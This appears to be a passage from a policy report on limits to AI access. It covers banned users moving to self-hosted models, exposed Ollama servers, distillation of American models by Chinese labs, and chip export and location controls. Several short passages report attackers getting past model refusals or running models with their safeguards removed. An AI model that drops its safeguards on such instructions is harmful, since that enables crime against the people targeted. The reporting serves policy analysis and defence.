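OpenAI described a similar split in its February 2025 threat report. Accounts that probably belonged to people in China had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool, which itself appeared to run on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. In all three cases, the user wanted a strong closed model for difficult engineering and a private model for the finished product. Banning such users makes it harder for them to build the next version but leaves the current one running. These users chose local models while they still had their accounts, so the ban did not cause that choice. They may have expected a ban or wanted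 to keep secret data on their own network.

More often, the users in Anthropic's report tried to keep using a hosted model. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic expected the people behind that operation to try to open more. A French-speaking hacker used only API keys stolen from paying customers in a month-long campaign against political parties. An extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stealing access costs almost nothing and provides a stronger model than a gaming card can run, so it is a strong alternative to self-hosting for criminals like these.

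Users also move between providers. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about suspected repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. If the same people were behind the activity on both platforms, they had returned to OpenAI's hosted models and also used Anthropic's.

None of the hacking, influence or surveillance cases shows a user who turned to a self-hosted model after Anthropic closed the account. This is only weak evidence that banned users don't make this move, because Anthropic selected the cases for being notable and can recognize a banned user only if that user comes back. In its records, someone who moved to a self-hosted model would look the same as someone who gave up. Anthropic has also classified the techniques used by 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That gives a sense of how many users a provider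 removes in a year, but not of how many continued elsewhere.

Evidence from attackers' own computers avoids part of this problem. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs of what attackers had typed into AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that refusals rarely stopped the attackers, whichever model they used. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to a version without them, which did the task.

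This is direct evidence that a restriction can cause a move, but it is a single case. More often, attackers had no need to move because the hosted models usually helped them in the end. If providers become better at refusing, more attackers may switch. However, Talos found its logs mainly on machines with hosted AI tools installed, so it would probably have missed attackers who had used only local models from the start.

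In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that a Russian military hacking group had used malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through an API run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Although the model was open-weight, the group still depended on a company that could cut off its access.

Offenders' preference for local models is probably clearest in image generation. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, published *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*. Its analysts found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The analysts examined 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The Foundation warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work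 offline, where nobody could detect them.

Offenders like these have a strong reason to avoid any service that keeps records, and an image model can run on a home computer. The forum study shows that a group of offenders can operate out of any provider's reach. But it counted images, not people who had been refused by a hosted service, so it doesn't show how many of these offenders would have used a hosted service if one had allowed it.

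Users seem more likely to self-host when they value secrecy more than quality and either have a task that a small model can do or can afford a large server. A state surveillance agency and an individual making illegal images can both meet these conditions, while a hacker who wants the best model for programming generally cannot. However, all but one of the cases in Anthropic's report involved models less capable than Anthropic's best, so open-weight models that trail the frontier by only months may soon be good enough for much of the same work.

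### Surveys of self-hosted servers

Two teams have tried to count self-hosted models by scanning the internet, but both could find only servers left open to outside connections, usually by mistake.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find services running any of 15 programs used with AI models. It identified them by characteristic page titles, network settings and other traces, and had found 320,102 by April 20, 2025. That total is not a count of self-hosted models, because it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and 37,242 of Open WebUI, an interface that can pass questions to OpenAI's API as well as to a local model. A server running several of the programs may also be counted more than once. Ollama, which does run models locally, accounted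 for 155,423 services, nearly half of the total.

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, scanned only for Ollama servers and found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The total is somewhat higher than the Ollama figure from Hou and colleagues, but this is not evidence of growth, because SentinelLABS and Censys counted every server that appeared during those months, while Hou and colleagues took a snapshot.

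At least 201 of the servers, or about one in 870, had instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could see only instructions that a server returned when queried, and an owner can also install a model that somebody has already altered. A researcher at SentinelOne, the parent company of SentinelLABS, told Carrier Management (2026) that people were using this capacity for all kinds of things, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

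Models without safeguards are easy to get. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or why. Somebody may want one to write fiction that an ordinary model refuses to write, or to test a company's defenses.

The surveys are better at showing where self-hosted models run. Hou and colleagues found 88,257 services on Amazon's machines, more than a quarter of the total. The operators of these services no longer depended on a model provider, but Amazon could still suspend them. SentinelLABS classified 32% of the servers it found as belonging to the largest cloud companies and another 32% as being on telecom or home networks, where often no company can stop the use. Nearly a fifth could not be clearly attributed to any type of network.

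These surveys probably include many hobbyists and careless companies but miss most of the people a provider would want to stop, because a careful criminal would not leave a server open for anyone to find. The 0.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much self-hosting is harmful.

### Do restrictions cause the move?

Many organizations run open-weight models even though no provider has restricted their access. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, all of which can buy American models. Privacy is another common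 reason, since a hospital or bank may not want to send its records to an outside provider.

Where the visible servers are also fits these ordinary motives. Hou and colleagues found 111,728 services in the United States and 56,593 in China. If country bans were the main reason for self-hosting, China would probably have had the most. The comparison is rough, because a server can be in a different country from its owner, and many foreign customers rent machines in the United States. Still, it suggests that a rise in self-hosting in China after a ban could have happened without the ban.

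Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing firms covered by Anthropic's ownership rule with similar firms that have other owners, which the rule did not affect. Suppose that 20% of Chinese-owned software firms in Singapore ran their own models before September 2025 and 45% did a year later. If the share among similar firms with other owners rose from 20% to 38%, the rule would account for only 7 points of the 25-point increase. The most informative comparison would be between firms just above and just below 50% Chinese ownership, which should otherwise be alike. However, the rule can also cover firms below 50% if Chinese owners control them.

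OpenAI's withdrawal from China is harder to use as evidence of how restrictions affect self-hosting, because Chinese companies announced discounts within days of OpenAI's email. Developers in China who had never used OpenAI could get many of the same discounts but had not lost access to a model. If former OpenAI customers started self-hosting more often than these developers did, the block would be a likelier explanation than the discounts. Records held by Chinese cloud companies and model-sharing sites could show whether this happened.

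For harmful uses, researchers could start by studying what attackers do after a model refuses a request. The Talos logs record what an attacker asked, how the model answered and what the attacker did next. Researchers could count how often an attacker turns to a local model within a day of a refusal and compare this with how often the same attacker does so on other days. To include people who had moved completely to local models, they would also need logs from machines with those models.

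Investigators need to follow banned users for longer. Hackers tend to reuse servers, code and targets, so an investigator can sometimes recognize a group months later and look for signs of which model it is using. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts would be a good starting sample. Anthropic would have to share details of them with other providers and with the companies that scan the internet for self-hosted models, because no single company can see both the ban and where the user went next.

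## Can access to American models make up for missing chips?

Access to American models can make up for some missing chips, but probably not for most of them. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and avoid work it would otherwise do on its own hardware. This moves activity from the chip layer to the model-access layer, because the stronger model runs on the provider's chips.

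Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation lets a developer do several times as much with the same computing power. That would still leave Chinese start-ups well behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI), two of the best-known Chinese start-ups, combined.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to match the probabilities the "teacher" gives to every possible next piece of text. Providers don't reveal enough of these probabilities through their APIs, so outsiders train on the finished answers instead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains the difference in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and says "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers do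 today.

A stronger model can help train a weaker one at several stages. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to write new training examples, show its reasoning step by step, and remove errors and duplicates from existing data. They can also use it to grade the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

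Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one November 2024 paper, a Shanghai university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive question.

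### What providers and US agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger, 45-day campaign, according to a letter to two senators that The Standard describes. The table converts the exchanges into tokens using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

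| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

A developer can do a lot with this much text. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones, and Lambert's institute used about 20 billion to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. The amount attributed to DeepSeek is small compared with the others, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. But Anthropic's figures cover only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

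OpenAI had made a similar complaint in a February memo to a House committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026).

The US government published its own account on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claims that DeepSeek has run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. According to Executive Gov, the agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and say that it has cut their research and computing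 costs.

The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek's V3 model supposedly cost to train, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. It also leaves out all the earlier experiments, since it is roughly the price of renting chips for the final training run at $2 an hour.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Chinese government seems to have taken a milder position in private. Reuters reports that when US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

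### What it saves

Alibaba would not have needed many chips to produce this much text itself. If the Alibaba campaign yielded 720 billion tokens, the top of the range, and a server with eight chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, Alibaba would have needed about 1,500 chips for the 45 days. With 10,000 tokens per exchange and a server five times as fast, it would have needed about 120. Even 1,500 is small next to the 36,000 chips ByteDance planned to use at a single site in Malaysia.

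The answers are valuable mainly because they are better than the student model could write. Without them, a developer can pay experts to solve problems and record their reasoning, as American labs do on a large scale. It can also have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts, which uses more computing power. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, suspects that Chinese labs distill because it is far cheaper than managing human experts. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills.

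A developer can also run fewer experiments, since good data and a working example to copy leave it fewer approaches to try. This could save a lot of computing because most of a lab's research computing happens before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of such spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.AI and 9.6% at OpenAI.

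These shares give a rough upper limit on how much distillation could save. If it removed every cost except the final run, MiniMax's research budget would go 4.4 times as far (1 / 0.226) and Z.AI's 8.1 times. Real savings must be much smaller, because no developer can skip all of its experiments. But the limit is not strict, because good data can also shorten the final run, and MiniMax may already have been distilling during the period these figures cover.

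### What it cannot replace

Before a model can learn from a teacher's best answers, it must be pretrained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to pretrain even its small Qwen3-0.6B model, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). The high estimate for Alibaba's campaign, 720 billion tokens, is 2% of that. Distilled text can improve the mix of documents, but the developer still has to pretrain the model on its own or rented chips.

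Reinforcement learning also needs the developer's own chips. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating them uses most of the computing power. A teacher model's answers can help the student until some of its attempts succeed, but they can't replace those attempts.

Finally, a company needs chips to run the finished model for its users. Corvino estimates for ChinaTalk that Chinese firms use more than three times as much computing power for this as for training. Distillation can help by moving particular skills into a smaller model that costs less to run, which is one reason Beijing encourages manufacturers to use it. But a company still needs more chips as it gains users.

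### How much does it help?

The clearest public results come from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into several Qwen models that Alibaba had already pretrained. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% and 33.8% on the same tests.

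Epoch AI calculated that matching distillation's improvement with extra pretraining would have taken several times as much pretraining computation on the science test and hundreds of times as much or more on a second mathematics test. The large difference between subjects suggests that a developer can copy a narrow skill with little computation but needs more for general ability.

Other measurements point to savings of several times for broader ability, though each has a flaw as a guide to Chinese labs:

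- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound.
- The Apertus developers distilled small models from their own larger one and used 2 to 10 times less computing power than comparable small models had needed. They had the teacher's full probabilities, which a customer of Claude or GPT does not get.

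All of these student models are much smaller than a leading model. Nobody has published a test comparing a frontier-size model trained with a rival model's answers to the same model trained without them. CNAS estimates that such a test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data for it.

The savings may also shrink as models take on longer tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that a model that only imitates another's behavior gets much worse over a long series of steps. The paper concludes that it is still unclear how much of a frontier model's value a rival can recover.

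### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models are close?

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS makes the fullest case for a large effect. It argues that these skilled companies, in a fiercely competitive market, would be unlikely to run such big campaigns if they gained nothing from them. China also has fewer firms that supply expert-written training data, which suggests that its labs get this data from American models. And a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts".

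These arguments show that distillation is useful, but not that it is the main cause. Access to a model is cheap compared with chips, so a company would pay for it even if the benefit were modest. Beren thinks China has plenty of experts and could build its own data industry quickly if it had to. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from, and that this worked, though less efficiently.

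Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributes to reinforcement learning, which now produces a growing share of a model's ability. Distillation would contribute to this stage too if American models graded the student model's attempts on a large scale, as CNAS fears. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but in *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that labs couldn't afford to use the strongest models this way and that the numbers Anthropic reported were very small. He believes distillation mostly helps a lab get started in a new area and is becoming less important.

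Most people in this debate have something to gain from it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, while Lambert and Beren build models using distillation. The Chinese developers would prefer credit for their engineering.

It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In its April essay, it guesses that the gaps in ability and computing power haven't changed much over that time. If so, distillation may have helped Chinese labs keep pace without closing much of the gap. The essay predates Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems.

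Moonshot's own forecast is strong evidence that distillation can't replace chips. The company normally releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT. If distilled answers could replace most of the computing power it rents, losing those chips would not double its development time. However, Moonshot might be exaggerating to explain future delays.

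On this evidence, distillation seems more likely to be one of several reasons for a Chinese model's general ability than the main reason. It could still be the main reason that a model is good at a particular skill, such as using software tools.

Cutting Chinese labs off from American models would test whether that access makes up for missing chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would set labs back only temporarily and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with their own data. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5. It also attributed the delay to the new rule on foreign data centers. Because both restrictions arrived at about the same time, we can't tell how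 much of the delay each one caused.

### Why contracts govern this route

American chip rules don't cover distillation, because the customer receives text, not a chip or a model. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." CNAS says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not count answers from an API as controlled items.

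Distillation is not illegal in itself either, although CNAS argues that fraud committed to gain access probably is. The main restrictions are therefore in the providers' contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also bars Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude at all. A provider that discovers a breach can close the account, but the customer keeps the output it has already collected. If the customer trains a model on that output and publishes the weights, other developers can distill from that model without dealing with the American provider.

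In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to go further, saying that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The government had not blacklisted any company for this by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). CNAS warns that a listing might not stop American providers from answering a listed company's questions, because those answers are not controlled items.

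Providers have meanwhile made their models harder to learn from. Many now hide the step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful output for training another model. Anthropic uses software that looks for the large volumes of repetitive, narrow questions typical of distillation, and it shares warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. It has also tightened its checks on some types of customer. In October it stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

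Some of these defenses also hurt honest customers. Lambert recalls that researchers built early work on the reasoning Google's Gemini displayed, until Google hid it. The September advisory suggests that providers should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. The surest defense is to keep the best models private, but Lambert doubts any leading lab will risk giving up its API business.

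Lambert thinks that completely stopping distillation is almost impossible and that limiting chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic wants both. Chip controls probably limit distillers much more by restricting the pretraining and reinforcement learning they still have to do themselves than by restricting distillation. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation because collecting answers on a large scale takes advanced chips, but the provider's chips generate those answers. CNAS argues instead that a lab needs chips to use what it collects. However, training on the collected text takes few chips. If compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, even the high estimate for Alibaba adds only about 2% to the compute for a pretraining run of 36 trillion tokens.

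## Which combinations of controls close which routes?

A combination of controls stops an actor only if someone can block every route the actor can afford. If one such route stays open, the other controls only raise the actor's costs. The controls in force in December 2026 leave at least one affordable route open to a large Chinese developer. Two controls could come close to stopping a company that wants to avoid cloud checks, but very little would stop a person who can download a capable model.

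### The minimum cut

Network theory offers a way to find the cheapest set of controls that closes every route. A network is a set of points joined by links. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from start to finish, and the minimum cut is the one that costs least.

A diagram of the routes would have Nvidia on the left and a Chinese developer on the right. Three links carry chips from Nvidia to buyers in China, to foreign data centers and to American data centers. The developer can rent chips in foreign or American data centers, or buy servers that smugglers take out of the foreign ones. A separate path runs from the makers of chipmaking equipment through Chinese chip factories to the developer. The table gives each link an invented score for how hard it would be to close, counting money, staff and diplomatic trouble.

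| Link | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | 2 |
| All chip sales to foreign data centers | 20 |
| Rentals from foreign data centers | 5 |
| Smuggling from foreign data centers | 7 |
| Rentals from American data centers | 3 |
| Equipment sales to Chinese chip factories | 6 |

Washington could ban all chip sales to foreign data centers. This would end both renting and smuggling, but it would cost 20 because it would also hurt every honest customer. Closing the rental and smuggling links separately would cost only 12, so the minimum cut includes every link in the table except the second, at a total cost of 23.

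A government that pays for every control except those against smuggling spends 16, or 70% of the total, and the developer still has a path. If a new way of locating chips lowers the cost of stopping smugglers from 7 to 3, closing every path costs 19. If smugglers improve and that cost rises to 16, the blanket ban becomes cheaper than closing the links separately. The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on whole countries were closer to the blanket ban, while the rule of November 2026 is mostly designed to close the separate links.

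Governments can rarely close a link completely, so it also helps to ask how much each link can carry. Suppose the developer can get at most 40 units of computing power from foreign rentals, 10 from smugglers and 20 from Chinese factories, and the other links are shut. According to the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can pass through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest cut, which is 70 units here. If Washington then caps chip sales to the foreign data centers that supply both the rentals and the smugglers at 30 units, the developer can get at most 50, counting the 20 from Chinese factories. Catching every smuggler would not reduce that total, because the developer could rent all 30 units.

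Actors also find routes that nobody had anticipated. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Neither a license requirement for Nvidia's chips nor a ban on selling equipment to factories in China would have stopped this.

### Which control applies to which route

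The table below shows which of the main controls apply to each of the main routes. "Yes" means that the route must pass through a point where the control applies, although a determined actor may still get past it. The November 2026 rule appears under rentals because it targets them, even though its legal form is a license for chips.

| Route | Chip sale licenses and records | Rental rules and customer checks | Chip location checks | Limits on chipmaking equipment and memory | Model provider's rules |
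|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying American chips | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Renting chips abroad | No | Yes, for large rentals | No | No | No |
| Renting chips in the United States | No | Needs a new law | No | No | No |
| Buying smuggled chips | Partly | No | Yes, once the chips are running | No | No |
| Buying chips made in China | No | No | No | Yes, but slowly | No |
| Having chips made abroad through a front company | Partly, through factories' checks | No | No | No | No |
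| Using a closed model through an API | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Running an open-weight model on rented chips | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Running an open-weight model on one's own chips | Only for large purchases | No | No | No | No |

Each route has only one control that does much against it, so strengthening one control cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, even perfect location checks would do nothing about rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

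### A large Chinese developer

A company the size of ByteDance or Alibaba can afford every hardware route in the table. License requirements already cover its purchases of the best American chips, and since November 2026 they have also covered its large rentals abroad. Smuggling continues, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this to senators on December 3.

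Congress may soon add to these controls. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was that of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he signaled his support for the first time on December 3. The final text was still to come, so the details could change:

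- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also has language on Chinese firms' remote access to chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking where advanced chips are after they leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

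According to Faisal, the rental language concerns data centers overseas. Chinese firms might therefore still be able to rent chips in the United States after all three bills became law, unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act or added its powers to the defense bill. That gap could matter more than smuggling, because renting chips in America costs far less than buying a smuggled server. If American providers accept Chinese customers, US rental is the cheapest route left for a large developer that has lost its foreign data centers.

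None of these controls applies to chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures in China. ChinaTalk estimates that domestic chips provide 32% of the computing power available to Chinese firms. To limit this route, governments have to restrict the factories' supply of machines, spare parts, and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip). Existing rules restrict some of these supplies, and the MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

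Restricting servicing may matter as much as restricting new sales, because complex machines need regular repairs. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. Equipment controls take years to have their full effect, because they mainly slow the work of building new production lines and maintaining old ones. They would still hurt Huawei, because SMIC has little spare capacity and needs new machines to increase its output.

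Even a complete cutoff would leave the chips already in China. By ChinaTalk's count, these made up nearly two-thirds of Chinese firms' computing power in the spring of 2026. Washington might remove most of the rest within months by ending rentals, but the chips in China would matter less only as they wore out and American firms bought faster ones. A Chinese laboratory that needs a few thousand chips for one project could still find them in China for years.

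The complete set of controls for this case is therefore licenses for chip sales, licenses for foreign rentals, a law on American rentals, checks on where chips are, and limits on equipment and memory. Together they could keep the largest Chinese developers short of computing power and delay their biggest training runs, but they could not prevent a medium-sized run like the one that produced DeepSeek's V3.

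### A company that wants to avoid cloud checks

Export controls do not apply to a company in Texas that wants to train a very large model without the government knowing. The company could look for a cloud provider that does not check its customers, split the work among several providers, rent under another company's name, or buy its own chips.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks at cloud providers and a record of large chip sales would together cover most of this. Every large cluster begins with a sale by one of a few chip companies. If the Texas company bought the chips, it would appear in the sales record. If a cloud provider bought them, its KYC checks should show who uses them. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists, but the US government has no general record of domestic sales.

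Dividing the work is harder to prevent. Suppose a rule requires cloud providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how an auditor could calculate a customer's use from a provider's logs and bills:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

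Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the Texas company rents 1,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, it uses about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. If it does the same with four providers, none of them has anything to report, but the total is about 1.2 × 10^25.

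Only pooled records would show a customer's total use across cloud providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which providers share information, modeled on the way financial institutions exchange signs of fraud. Adding up a customer's use this way depends on KYC checks that identify the real owner behind each account. If one customer used four shell companies and the checks found only their four apparent owners, the pooled records would still show four small customers.

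A high total is also weak evidence that someone has trained a large model. Training one model across four providers is slow, because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, and many honest companies use several clouds for unrelated work. Providers can partly tell training from other work by looking at power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only with cooperative customers, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers. If a classifier missed 5% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs, and one job in 100 was training, it would correctly flag 95 of 10,000 jobs and wrongly flag 495, so a flag would justify little more than further questions.

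If the company buys its own chips, a sales record shows how much computing it could do, but not what it uses the chips for. A meter on each chip could provide this information. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have one. If the companies started now, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

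For the next several years, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and sales records could make it hard to assemble a very large cluster in secret, but they would do much less to prevent secret use of a few hundred chips. A hundred front companies could each buy a few servers, but they would all have to move the servers to one place, find power for them and keep quiet about it.

### A user banned by a model provider

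A person who loses an account because of harmful use needs far less computing power than a company does. A small model runs on a gaming card, which anyone can buy from a shop without a sales record or export license. Once a developer has published the weights of a capable model, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. A ban by OpenAI or Anthropic then closes one route, but the person can still run a downloaded model at almost no cost.

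Three points of control remain. The earliest is the developer's decision to publish the model. Before release, users can reach the model only through the developer, which can test it for dangerous abilities, remove some of them, delay publication or offer the model only through an API. This is the only control at the model-access layer that covers every user, but no single government can impose it on all developers. An American rule on release, for example, would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

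Not publishing a model also delays the spread of its capabilities only briefly, because another developer will probably publish something similar within months. The delay still helps if others use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the closed model has already found.

After a model's weights are released, companies that host models or rent out chips can still refuse some users. Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models have to rent servers, and a cloud provider can end the rental if it learns of abuse. A model-sharing site can take down versions with the safeguards removed. These measures make harmful use less convenient, but they don't affect small models run on home computers or copies that people have already downloaded.

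The last point of control is where the harm would happen. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders, and a software maker can repair a flaw before attackers use it. These defenses work the same way whether a person uses Claude, a downloaded Qwen model or no AI at all. They are the most dependable control for this user, though each covers only one kind of harm. Guarding a bank or a laboratory does not stop a person from generating illegal images offline, so police have to find the offender or the people who share the images.

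### Are the supporting tools ready?

Several of these controls depend on someone checking facts abroad. Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgment, not tests, to rate ten methods that they think the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. The table shows six of them.

| Method | Is it in use? | How well it detects violations | How intrusive it is |
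|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Similar methods are | Low | Not intrusive |
| Visits to data centers | Yes | High | Intrusive |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | No | High | Fairly intrusive |
| Timing a chip's replies to find its location | No | High | Not intrusive |
| Thorough customer checks | Yes | Medium | Not intrusive |
| Auditing the computing power supplied to each customer | No | Medium | Fairly intrusive |

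#### Location checks

The timing method uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away.

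Estimates of the accuracy of chip location verification vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, while Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center from another nearby.

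Location verification seems close to ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Chip makers could add it through a software update, without changing the hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure would buy about 23 B300 servers at American prices.

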